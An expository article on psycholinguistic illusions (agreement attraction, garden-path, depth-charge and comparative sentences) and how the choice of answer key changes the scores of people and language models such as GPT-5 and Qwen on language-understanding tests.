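# Deciding what counts as correct when people reliably make errors: scoring humans and language models on language-understanding tests

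## Language-understanding tests and the errors people reliably make

A language-understanding test is a set of short written tasks that measure how well a reader understands sentences. Psychologists and linguists give these tests to people, and computer scientists give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers then often compare the scores and conclude that a model handles some kind of sentence better than people do, worse, or equally well.

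That comparison needs an agreed right answer, which most sentences have. But many fluent speakers misread some sentences in the same way, and whoever builds a test from those sentences has to decide whether the right answer is the one that follows from the rules of the language or the one that people give. That decision can change whether the same model's score is excellent or poor.

### What a test consists of

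A test has items, a question about each item, an answer key and a score. In natural language inference tests, each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The respondent takes the premise as true and decides whether the hypothesis is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The answer key lists the answers that the test-builder treats as correct, which computer scientists also call gold labels. The score is the share of items on which the respondent's answer matches the key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, describe using one label per item and reporting plain accuracy as the usual practice in AI.

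Every answer key is based on a target behaviour, which is what the test-builder thinks a person or model ought to do on the item. On easy items, the target behaviour is too obvious to mention.

Another common format is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated about 350,000 such pairs from templates. The simplest is "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". Human participants saw both sentences in a pair on screen and chose the more acceptable one.

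A language model can take the same test without any instructions. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the researcher reads those probabilities off. After "The author", the model passes if it gives "laughs" a higher probability than "laugh". Many researchers report surprisal instead, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

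surprisal(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits and a word with probability 1/16 has 4, so less expected words have higher surprisal. Comparing the surprisals of single words works only if the error is in one word and can be detected from the words before it. "Most students have ever lived here" is wrong because of how "most" combines with "ever", whereas "No students have ever lived here" is good English. For such cases, Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences.

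The researcher can also ask the model directly, with a question such as "Which of these two sentences is better English?" Hu and Levy warn against using one method in place of the other in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). The model's answer depends on how it handles questions about sentences as well as on how it handles the sentences themselves.

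A test-builder who has the model's probabilities must still choose what to reward. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims. A test can check whether a model picks the right form of any verb, common or rare, which shows how systematic its knowledge is. Or it can check whether the verbs the model is likely to produce in a given position have the right form. A model that gets likely verbs such as "is" right but unlikely ones such as "rusts" wrong does well on the second test and badly on the first.

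### Characteristic errors and what they resemble

In the sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the shelf," the verb should be "is", because English verbs agree in number with their subject and the subject here is the singular "key". "Cabinets" is just the noun next to the verb. Linguists call this kind of mistake agreement attraction. Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, studied it by asking students to complete spoken openings such as "The key to the cabinets". Careful, educated speakers make the mistake too. Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009), in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, give an example based on words of Ronald Reagan: "The sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand."

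A characteristic error is a wrong answer that many people, though not necessarily most, give to the same kind of item for the same reason. For example, speakers who begin a sentence with "the key to the cabinets" use a plural verb only in a minority of cases. Readers accept the plural verb more readily, and *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* describes such sentences as often perceived as grammatical. The error is characteristic because the plural noun "cabinets" regularly leads different people to make it.

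An answer can also fail to match the key for other reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a random slip, in which a person who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth marks that claim true on one occasion but, when tired or distracted, false on another. The paper also gives an example of real ambiguity, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be what talks. Common sense favours the bird, but a reader who notices the other meaning has not misread the sentence.

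People can also disagree because the answer is a matter of opinion. One published test includes a question about whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive, and its answer key lists "unsupportive". When Ying and colleagues had people rate the remark on a sliding scale, the ratings varied widely, and no fact about English determines which of those people is right.

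Chew and colleagues write the sources of error as a sum. If person i labels item j on occasion t, then

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where Y is the answer given, μ the true answer, β the part of the error that comes with the item, ρ the part that comes with the person (someone without medical training may misjudge a medical claim every time), and σ the passing lapse. The Venus slip belongs in σ. For matters of opinion they let the true answer itself differ from person to person.

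Characteristic errors and ambiguity both belong in β, because both come with the item and recur across people. If a third of respondents give an answer that differs from the key, the count is the same whether the sentence led them into an error or fairly allows two readings. Repeated testing can rule out random slips, but distinguishing error from ambiguity takes an argument about what the sentence can mean, or evidence about why people answered as they did.

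For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 inference items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of the explanations for it. In one item, the premise is that "they made little effort" to convert local people in Asia despite the presence of the Jesuits, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator labelled this as entailment, with an explanation that had nothing to do with Jesuits, and later rejected that explanation. If that label had gone into an answer key, every respondent who read the sentences correctly would have lost a point.

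The procedure works for mistakes that people recognise when they come back to them, so it would miss a sentence that misleads the same reader twice. Errors that people reliably make also don't clearly fit the usual division of labels into valid and invalid. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical problems as the typical causes of annotation error, and contrasts them with genuine ambiguity and subjectivity. Someone who accepts the cabinets sentence may have been attentive and understood the instructions, yet standard English has no second reading on which "are" is correct.

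Bock and Miller mention the view that speakers who say "the key to the cabinets are" are following a rule of their own rather than making an error, perhaps because of their dialect or a change under way in the language. If so, a test that marks "are" as wrong would be scoring them incorrectly. Bock and Miller doubted this view because the mistakes occur mostly when the nearby noun is plural, which a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun would not explain. Still, a test-builder who marks "are" as wrong has adopted standard English as the measure, and should be aware of that choice.

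### Competence and performance

Linguists have an established way to explain how people can know a rule and still sometimes break it. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations, under limits of memory, time and attention. His theory described an ideal speaker who has no such limits and makes no "errors (random or characteristic)" in applying the language. On this view, the plural verb after "cabinets" is an error of performance. The illusion is also short-lived, which supports this view. According to *Parsers and Grammars*, people recover from it easily once they reflect.

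Performance can also make a correct sentence sound wrong. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which follows the rules of English but which nearly everyone fails to understand on first reading. Chomsky therefore distinguished "grammatical" from "acceptable", which describes how natural and easy a sentence is. A test that asks people which sentence sounds better measures acceptability. If its answer key comes from a grammar book, it scores judgments of acceptability as if they were judgments of grammaticality.

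Researchers disagree about whether the distinction applies to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to them directly. A model may fail because of the wording of the prompt or the required answer format and still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns. A single result, whether a failure or a success, therefore does not prove whether the model has the ability. *XCOMPS* (2025) treats typed answers as evidence of performance, activity inside the network as evidence of competence, and word probabilities as somewhere between the two.

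Ziv and colleagues reject the analogy. People have trouble with the mouse sentence because they run short of working memory, whereas nothing in the design of current models suggests that more time or memory would change how they treat it. The probabilities that models assign measure how likely a sentence is, not whether it is correct. The mouse sentence is correct but unlikely, and making a verb agree with the wrong noun is a fairly likely error. Ziv and colleagues also see no particular reason to think that a model answering a typed question draws on any inner notion of correctness.

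The point about likelihood seems right, and it affects every test that relies on probabilities. The point about time is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering, since they get something like a second look. But none of this justifies the ranking in *XCOMPS* as it stands. Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Asking has limits with people too, and Chomsky remarked that speakers' reports about their own knowledge of language may be mistaken.

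### Human-level and human-like

Ying and colleagues call a model "human-level" if it is at least as accurate as people, and "human-like" if it shows the same pattern of answers, errors and uncertainty. If people and a model each get 80 of 100 items right, the model is human-level. But it is not human-like if people fail on sentences like the one about the cabinets and the model fails on short sentences with unusual words. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that this combination is common, with models reaching human scores on several language tasks while processing language in strikingly different ways from people.

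Whether a model should give correct answers or match human ones depends on the task. Ying and colleagues think that copying human errors may do harm in theorem proving, where proofs are right or wrong. They also think that a single fixed label makes no sense for judgments of humour or moral permissibility, where a model should match the spread of human answers. Subject-verb agreement falls between these cases. It has a rule, as mathematics does, but the rule is part of a language that people made and use, and many researchers test models on agreement to learn about people.

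### Following the grammar or following people

Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, take up the cabinets sentence and ask directly: "Should LMs follow the ideal grammar or mimic human's (sometimes) errorful behavior?" (LMs are language models.)

Marvin and Linzen had already leaned towards using the grammar as the standard. They did not regard human accuracy as a ceiling and saw no reason not to aim for 100%. In a two-page 2019 version of the paper, they wrote that they would ultimately like models that, unlike humans, make no errors, but that matching people would be "an impressive first step". In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, Arehalli and Linzen (2024) hoped instead to explain how human sentence processing breaks down. For that purpose, a model that never wrote "the key to the cabinets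 are" would be a failure. Linzen is an author of both papers, and the two aims are compatible because the models serve different purposes.

If models failed where people fail, and for the same reason, the choice of how to score would matter little. A wrong answer on the cabinets sentence would mean the same thing whether a person or a model gave it. The test-builder could score by the grammar and print the human score beside the model's, so readers could see how much of the human weakness the model shared. Progress would follow a single scale from worse than people to human-level to flawless, as "first step" suggests.

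The models that Zhang and colleagues tested, none newer than the GPT-3 family, did not consistently fall for misleading sentences or consistently read them literally. A model can therefore give the human answer, or the correct one, for reasons unrelated to grammar or to how people read. Marvin and Linzen foresaw two such shortcuts. A model might choose a plural verb whenever a sentence contains several nouns, or always choose a singular verb because singular forms are more frequent. To detect these shortcuts, they varied whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural, which gives four possible openings for the cabinets sentence.

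| Opening | Correct verb | Reader misled by a plural neighbour | Shortcut: several nouns, so plural | Shortcut: always singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | **are** | **are** | **is** |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are | is |

If a test used only the second opening and scored answers by the grammar, the always-singular model would score higher than the human reader, even though it would also produce "the keys to the cabinets is". Scoring the same test by resemblance to the misled reader would make the always-plural model look human-like, even though it would also produce "the key to the cabinet are", which hardly anyone says.

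## Why people misread certain sentences

A model that always picks a plural verb will follow "The key to the cabinets" with "are", as people sometimes do, but it doesn't share the weakness that leads people to make this error. To tell whether a model does share it, test-builders have to know what raises the human error rate and what doesn't affect it. Psychologists have worked this out in some detail for a handful of sentence types. They agree less on whether people's errors on these sentences should count as failures.

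### A verb that agrees with the wrong noun

Bock and Miller played recorded sentence openings to 40 students, who repeated each one as fast as they could and then finished the sentence however they liked. The students made 50 agreement errors in 320 attempts after openings with a singular subject followed by a plural noun, such as "The key to the cabinets". They made only 2 in 320 after openings with two singular nouns, such as "The key to the cabinet". These second openings are control sentences, which have the same content but lack the feature that misleads people. The low error rate on them rules out general carelessness about verbs. Openings with a plural subject followed by a singular noun, such as "The keys to the cabinet", led to only 7 errors.

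Speakers do not seem to make agreement errors because they forget the subject by the time they reach the verb. Bock and Miller tested this by lengthening the openings of sentences, for example to "The key to the ornate Victorian cabinets". The students made 25 errors after the long openings and 25 after the short ones, even though the extra words strained their memory enough that they misrepeated long openings nearly three times as often. Students who did well on a separate test of memory while speaking were also no better at agreement (the correlation was 0.05).

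Speakers made about as many errors when a singular subject referred to several things as when it referred to one. "The label on the bottles" refers to many labels, one on each bottle, whereas "the key to the cabinets" refers to one key. If people made the verb agree with what they were picturing, openings like the first should have produced more plural verbs, but they produced 19 errors and openings like the second produced 18. In a second experiment, with 64 people, it made no difference whether the neighbouring noun named a person or a thing.

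So the neighbour's plural form matters, while its meaning has hardly any effect. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) describes an explanation for readers' errors that goes back to Wagers and colleagues. A reader stores each noun in memory with its number, its case (the form that marks a noun as subject or object) and its position in the sentence. After reading "the key", the reader expects a singular verb. When the verb is "are" instead, the reader searches memory for a plural noun in subject position. No noun fits completely, but "cabinets" is plural, so readers sometimes retrieve it as the subject and miss the error. "Cabinet" fits less well because it is singular, which is why far fewer people accept "The key to the cabinet are rusty".

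If this is right, a neighbour that looks more like a subject should cause more errors. This holds in German, where speakers make more errors after "die Demonstrationen", which could also be a subject, than after "den Demonstrationen", which could not. But Turk and Neu also report that this kind of ambiguity makes no difference in Turkish or Armenian, and that in French it goes with fewer errors. Nobody has a settled explanation for these differences. A human error rate measured in English is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on the translated sentence.

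### A first reading that lingers

In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", readers usually think at first that Anna is dressing the baby. Then they reach "spit up", which needs a subject, and the only noun available is "the baby". That leaves "dressed" without an object, so "Anna dressed" means that Anna dressed herself. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence, because its opening leads readers to a misreading they later have to give up.

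*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) tested the general assumption that readers either recover completely from a misreading or end up with no real interpretation of the sentence. In one experiment, 36 students read sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" at their own pace and then answered "Did Bill hunt the deer?" They said yes 28.6% of the time, and 43.7% of the time when "the deer" was replaced with "the deer that was brown and graceful". In control sentences, which gave Bill something else to hunt ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"), the figures were 10.7% and 16.3%. The students rated themselves nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, which makes guessing an unlikely explanation.

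These students might never have found the correct structure, so Christianson and colleagues asked another 24 students about both halves of sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor". The students answered wrongly only 15.0% of the time when asked whether the steak fell to the floor, but 73.3% of the time when asked whether Harry chewed the steak. They had correctly made the steak the subject of "fell" but had also kept it as the object of "chewed".

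These answers are hard to score because a man who is out hunting when a deer runs past may well be hunting that deer. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) points out that the accurate answer to the hunting question is "not necessarily", although it also counts "no" as correct and "yes" as wrong. Christianson and colleagues avoided this problem by using verbs like "dress" and "bathe". "Anna dressed", with no object, means that she dressed herself, so readers can't reasonably infer that she dressed the baby. They gave 16 students sentences with both kinds of verb, in the garden-path order and with the clauses reversed. In the reversed order, the sentence about Anna began with the baby spitting up and ended with "while Anna dressed".

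| Verb in the "while" clause | Wrong "yes" answers, garden-path order | Wrong "yes" answers, clauses reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Means "oneself" without an object (dress, bathe) | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| Leaves the object open (hunt, write) | 75.0% | 49.0% |

In sentences with "dressed", most of the errors disappear when the clauses are swapped, so word order caused most of them. With verbs like "hunted", people get about half the answers wrong even when the word order isn't misleading. Many of the answers marked wrong with these verbs are ordinary guesses about what was probably happening.

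Amouyal and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They showed each of 456 sentence-question pairs to ten people, and each person saw only one pair, so nobody could learn from earlier examples. Accuracy was 95.4% on simple questions ("Did the deer run into the woods?") and 37.0% on questions about the possible misreading, averaged over both clause orders. Replacing the deer with something that men do not usually hunt ("While the man hunted the child ran into the woods") helped more than reversing the clauses. For the plausible hunting sentences, the benefit of reversal fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), but for verbs like "wash" it was clear. The 37.0% therefore only partly reflects how badly people recover from a garden path.

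### Clauses inside clauses

The mouse sentence that nearly everyone fails to understand ("The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died") has one clause inside another clause inside a third, which linguists call double centre-embedding. This structure is so hard to follow that many readers don't notice when a verb is missing. For example, "The letter that the lawyer who the bank had hired wrote was lost" is grammatical, but "The letter that the lawyer who the bank had hired was lost" is not. The letter, the lawyer and the bank each need a verb, but the second sentence has only two verbs and none for the lawyer.

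*Memory limitations and structural forgetting* (Gibson and Thomas, 1999) explains why people misread sentences of this type. A reader who has to keep three unfinished clauses in mind forgets one of them, so the ungrammatical sentence seems complete. Bock and Miller looked for a similar role for memory in agreement errors but didn't find one.

### "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored"

"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" comes from Wason and Reich (1979), *A verbal illusion*. Nearly everyone takes it as advice to look after every head injury, however slight. It literally means the opposite, which is easiest to see by starting with a sentence of the same form that people read correctly, "No mistake is too small to be corrected."

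1. A mistake that is "too small to be corrected" is so small that it is not right to correct it. The word "too" brings in a hidden "not".
2. "No mistake is" denies that there are any such mistakes.
3. So it is right to correct every mistake, however small.

The same steps work for the head injury.

1. An injury that is "too trivial to be ignored" is so trivial that it is not right to ignore it. This is already peculiar, since being trivial is normally a reason for ignoring something.
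2. "No head injury is" denies that there are any such injuries.
3. So it is right to ignore every head injury, however trivial.

Researchers call this a depth-charge sentence. Paape, Vasishth and von der Malsburg (2020) write in *Quadruplex Negatio Invertit?* that the vast majority of speakers take it to mean the opposite of its literal meaning, and they call the effect "the strongest and most persistent linguistic illusion known to the field". Warning people that something is wrong with the sentence helps some, but the misreading remains common. One reason is probably the number of negative ideas to combine: "no", the hidden "not" in "too", "trivial" (not serious) and "ignore" (not attend to). Another is that the literal meaning is terrible advice, so a reader who loses track of the negatives can easily settle on the obvious, sensible meaning instead.

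Some linguists think "too" after "no" has two readings in English. On that view, the popular interpretation is one of the sentence's correct meanings, so people who read it that way have not misread it.

### "More people have been to Russia than I have"

"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until someone asks what it means. "More people" needs a second number of people to compare with the first. In "More students have been to Russia than teachers have," the second number is the number of teachers who have been there, but "than I have" gives no such number. The problem is easier to see with the missing words written out, as in "More people have been to Russia than I have been to Russia."

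In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) had 494 people rate how natural such sentences sound on a seven-point scale. Each person saw 30 test sentences mixed with 64 ordinary ones. Participants rated "More students have been to Russia than I have" just as natural as "Many students have been to Russia more than I have", a control sentence that makes sense. They rated the version ending in "than we have" slightly less natural than the one ending in "than I have".

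The illusion weakened with a full noun. Compared with the control, "than teachers have", ratings were 0.88 standard deviations lower for "than the teachers have" and 2.74 lower for "than the teacher has". These differences are measured on the scale that the statistical analysis assumes underlies the seven-point ratings. Earlier theories did not predict them, and a theory of this illusion should therefore explain its strength as well as its existence.

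### Misreading as a failure

One family of explanations treats these errors as real failures to work out what a sentence means. Sometimes readers fail because their memory is limited, as with the missing verb, and sometimes because they stop too early. Christianson and colleagues concluded that the goal of reading is often a representation that is "good enough" to satisfy the reader, and the theory is now called "good-enough processing".

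In the garden-path sentence, the reader gets stuck at "spit up" because it has no subject, and solves the problem by taking "the baby" from the first clause. A thorough reader would then go back and drop the idea that Anna dressed the baby. Most people don't, since by then everything seems to make sense.

On this account, the longer readers have held a wrong belief, the harder it should be to discard. Christianson and colleagues tested this by moving one noun. In "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor", readers reach "steak", the thing Harry seems to be chewing, just before "fell" shows that they have misread the sentence. In "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor", they reach it five words earlier. Wrong answers about Harry rose from 50.8% with the first sentence to 73.3% with the second. When the clauses were reversed, so that readers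 had no wrong belief to discard, moving the noun made almost no difference (47.5% against 50.8%).

This is good evidence because the two versions mean the same thing, describe an equally likely event, and differ mainly in how long the reader is mistaken.

### Misreading as a good guess

The other family of explanations starts from the fact that people often say things they don't mean. Speakers slip, writers leave out words, and listeners mishear. A sensible listener allows for this and works out what the speaker probably meant, given the words that arrived. Psychologists call this noisy-channel inference. It follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

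P(meant | heard) ∝ P(meant) × P(heard | meant)

The left side is the probability that the speaker meant a certain message, given the words the listener heard. P(meant) is the prior, or how likely anyone is to want to express that message. P(heard | meant) is the likelihood, or the probability that a speaker with that message would end up producing those words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each possible message's product by the total of all the products gives probabilities that add up to one.

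Invented numbers can illustrate the calculation for the head injury sentence. Suppose that 99% of people who write a sentence like this want to say that every head injury needs attention, and 1% want to say that all head injuries can be ignored. Suppose also that a writer with the sensible message produces this muddled wording 5% of the time, and a writer with the literal message produces it 90% of the time.

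- Sensible message: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495
- Literal message: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

The probability of the sensible message is 0.0495 / (0.0495 + 0.009), or about 85%. The literal message fits the words far better, but so few people would want to express it that the sensible one is still more likely. A reader who chooses the sensible message has ignored the grammar but has probably understood what the writer meant.

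The result depends on how careful the writer is. If the writer's chance of making the slip falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the probability that they meant the sensible message drops to about 35%, and the literal message becomes the more likely one.

If people reason in this way, they should misread a depth-charge sentence more often when the intended meaning is more plausible, and when a slip in expressing that meaning could more easily produce the sentence. Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023), in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, found both effects over four experiments. For instance, "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored" expresses the sensible message and differs only slightly from the famous sentence.

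The plausibility result does little to distinguish the two families of explanation, because a reader who gives up on the grammar would also fall back on whatever is plausible. The effect of likely slips distinguishes them better, because good-enough reading gives no particular reason to expect more errors when one sentence could more easily turn into another.

### Predicting the strength of an illusion

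The most ambitious test of the inference account so far is the 2025 study of the Russia sentence, in which Zhang, Wang and Shain tried to calculate the probabilities in the formula and predict the ratings from them.

To find out what the faulty sentences could have been meant to say, the researchers first asked 199 people to turn them into sensible ones with as few edits as possible. Roughly four in five of the 5,970 answers had a plausible meaning. At least half of the answers changed the comparison from the number of people to the number of visits ("Students have been to Russia more than I have"). Others compared two groups of people, and a few added a denial ("... but I haven't").

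For the prior, the researchers took the probability that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gives to each repaired sentence. They picked a model whose probabilities, according to earlier work, do not show this illusion. For the likelihood they counted the word edits d between the repaired sentence and the faulty one and used

P(heard | meant) ∝ e^(−d)

so that each further edit makes the slip about 2.7 times less likely. They multiplied the prior by the likelihood, divided by GPT-2's probability for the faulty sentence itself, and averaged the result over all the plausible repairs of that sentence.

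Adding this average improved a statistical model of the ratings that already included the faulty sentence's own probability (adjusted for length and rare words), its place in the experiment and the rating of its control sentence. A rise of one standard deviation in the average went with a rise of 0.31 on the continuous scale assumed to underlie the seven-point ratings, compared with 0.10 for the adjusted sentence probability. The pattern was the same with OPT, a larger language model, and with an older set of ratings.

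The calculation captures part of the difference between "than I have" and "than the teacher has", which is a success for the inference account. But some of the choices behind the calculation favour that account. Asking for as few edits as possible builds in the assumption that small slips are the likely ones, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also reminded participants beforehand that "more" can compare either numbers or frequencies, which may have suggested those two repairs.

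The average also predicted ratings better than the probability of the single best repair did, which is hard to explain if readers pick the most probable meaning. When the analysis included both measures, sentences with a more probable best repair got slightly lower ratings. The researchers suspect that their crude way of counting edits caused this. Their calculation often ranked repairs like "More novelists have loved alcohol more than the movie stars have" first because they are only one word away from the faulty sentence, but few people made them. The researchers also leave open why the illusion vanishes in "than I have been to Russia", which has the same fault and only spells out the missing words.

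### Evidence against the inference account

The sentences about Anna and the baby are the clearest evidence that people do more than work out what the writer probably meant. If that were all they did, they should say that Anna dressed the baby about equally often for both clause orders. The event is equally plausible in both, and each order is one word away from a sentence in which Anna dresses the baby. The garden-path version would become "While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute *it* spit up on the bed", and the reversed version would end with "while Anna dressed *it*". But people said that Anna dressed the baby 65.6% of the time for the garden-path version and 12.5% for the reversed version.

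A defender could reply that writers leave out "it" more easily in the middle of a sentence than at the end. That may be true, but it would need evidence, and it would have to account for a very large difference. Good-enough reading explains both that difference and the effect of where the word "steak" appears, without further assumptions.

Agreement errors in speech are a second problem. The students who said "The key to the cabinets are" were producing their own sentences, so they didn't have to guess what another speaker meant. They failed to follow a rule. But someone who hears such a sentence and lets it pass has good reason to treat the plural verb as noise, because speakers often make this slip.

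In a 2024 study by Paape, which Zhang, Wang and Shain discuss, most participants said they understood sentences like the Russia one, but only some of them also marked the sentences as incorrect. If inference means spotting an error and mentally correcting it, many of these readers weren't doing it. Zhang, Wang and Shain answer that the theory describes which interpretation people should reach, not the mental steps, conscious or unconscious, that they take to reach it. Readers could therefore be using good-enough shortcuts to arrive at roughly the right inference.

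That is a fair reading of the theory, but it means that evidence about what readers notice can no longer count against the theory. Its support has to come from accurate quantitative predictions, which the 2025 study tried to provide.

### Two accounts, one answer key

The evidence supports different explanations for different sentences. Someone who says that Anna dressed the baby has almost certainly made a mistake, so it is right to mark "yes" as wrong. In the deer example, marking "yes" as wrong also penalises people for a reasonable guess.

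The Russia sentence gives the inference account its strongest support. It has no coherent literal meaning, so a person who reads it as comparing how often people have been there has probably chosen the most sensible interpretation available. The depth-charge sentence is harder to classify. It has a literal meaning that many people can't find even after a warning, which looks like failure. Yet the meaning they settle on is very likely what anyone who wrote the sentence wanted to say. Whether their answer counts as correct depends on whether the answer key is based on the literal meaning or the writer's probable intention.

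An answer key of the second kind requires an assumption about how careful the writer was. In the invented example, the sensible reading of the head-injury sentence was 85% likely if the writer was careless and 35% likely if the writer was careful. Respondents are seldom told who wrote a test item, so they have to decide how much carelessness to allow for.

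## Where people and models fail on the same material

Researchers have given language models many of the sentence types that mislead people, often with the same questions. Models misread some of them, interpret others almost perfectly, and make a few mistakes that nobody has observed in human readers. The results depend on the type of sentence, the size of the model and how much the model reasons before it answers.

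### Seven difficult structures

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, testing people and 31 models on seven structures, each with a matched control sentence. Four of the structures are garden paths. The other three are double centre-embedding, the depth-charge sentence and similarity-based interference, in which a reader must distinguish between two people with similar descriptions, such as a banker and a barber.

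The human participants were native English speakers. They saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and then had five seconds to answer a question about it. The researchers counted late answers as wrong. As in their earlier garden-path study, each person saw only one test sentence and ten people answered each sentence-question pair, which gave 5,380 answers. The models received the sentence and the question together, after a few worked examples that contained none of the seven structures.

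People averaged 28.3% on the difficult sentences. GPT-5 averaged 93.7% on the three structures that are not garden paths but only 46.8% on the four that are. It was tested at a low reasoning setting because OpenAI doesn't let users turn reasoning off. At the high setting it gained 23.6 percentage points on average, all of them on garden paths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column adds the reported gain to the low-setting score.

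| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | 92 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | 94 |
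| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? | 36.9 | 100 | 99 |

The table leaves out the depth-charge sentences, whose scores depend on whether the answer key follows the literal meaning. Some of the other keys are debatable too. The key for the policeman sentence is "no", though someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights.

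With high reasoning, GPT-5 averages 88.5% on garden paths, so most of its weakness there disappears when it reasons for longer. Few other models improved as much. OpenAI's o3 gained 21 points on the hunting sentences, but Qwen-8B, a much smaller open model, lost 27. The smallest Qwen model lost an average of 25.7 points across all seven structures.

People scored 13.3% on the hunting sentences, far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Late answers probably explain little of this, because people got nearly all the simple questions right in the earlier study, which had the same time limit. So most participants who answered the hunting question wrongly had settled on the wrong reading.

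This makes the scores of weak models misleading. Qwen-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, used as a measure of its size. It averaged 47.7%, which is close to chance, but that put it ahead of people on six of the seven structures and ahead of the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family. Qwen-4B got only 3% of the hunting sentences right, and Qwen-32B got 5%. On these sentences, a model that processes more of the sentence can score lower than one that guesses, because guessing gets about half the answers right and arriving at the same wrong reading as people gets almost none.

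### Too weak or too strong to look human

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant therefore also checked whether each model did better on the control sentences than on the difficult ones, as people do. They found this gap mainly in models of moderate ability, a range they call the "sweet spot".

The smallest Qwen model was below that range for interference. It got 52% of the difficult sentences and 51% of their controls right, so the feature that misleads people made no difference to it. Llama-3B was within the range for double centre-embedding, with 59% on the difficult sentences and 80% on the controls. GPT-5 was above the range for interference, with 100% on both.

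As a model family improves, it can begin to show the human pattern and later lose it, and the range in which it shows the pattern differs by sentence structure. Every OpenAI model except GPT-4o was already past that range on interference, whereas almost all the models that reasoned at length still showed the human gap on garden paths. A researcher who tests a single model may therefore judge it human-like or not because of its size.

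The rule is hard to refute because a model counts against it only if it lacks the gap while both a smaller and a larger model in the same family have it. For six of the structures, at most two of the 28 models that could have broken the rule did so. Models broke it more often on the hunting sentences, and the researchers suggest that this is because people's gap was small there (13.3% against 19.1%). "Too strong" is also an odd description of GPT-5 on those sentences, since at low reasoning it did badly on both the difficult ones (32% correct) and the controls (27%), perhaps because "yes" is a reasonable guess whichever clause comes first.

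Models can also be compared with people by ranking the seven structures from hardest to easiest for each. Larger models' rankings were generally closer to the human one. The closest was that of OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in two swaps between neighbouring structures and had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Yet o4-mini averaged about 63% correct, more than twice the human score, so a model can closely resemble people on this measure and still be far more accurate.

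### The first reading of a garden path

In their earlier study, Amouyal and colleagues found that models struggle with the hunting sentences and others like them. The best model, o1-preview, answered 78% of the questions about the misreading correctly, about twice the human score. Changes that made the sentences easier for people, such as replacing the deer with a child, generally helped the models too. Within each model family, the items that were hard for larger models more closely matched those that were hard for people.

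They also asked models to split each sentence in two. The right answer for the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A wrong answer here can't be defended as a guess about what probably happened, because the task is to show which words belong together. Every model did worse on the garden-path order, and nearly all scored above 90% when the clauses were reversed. But the reversed sentences are also easier to split because "while" stands between the two clauses, so a model can cut there without analysing the sentence.

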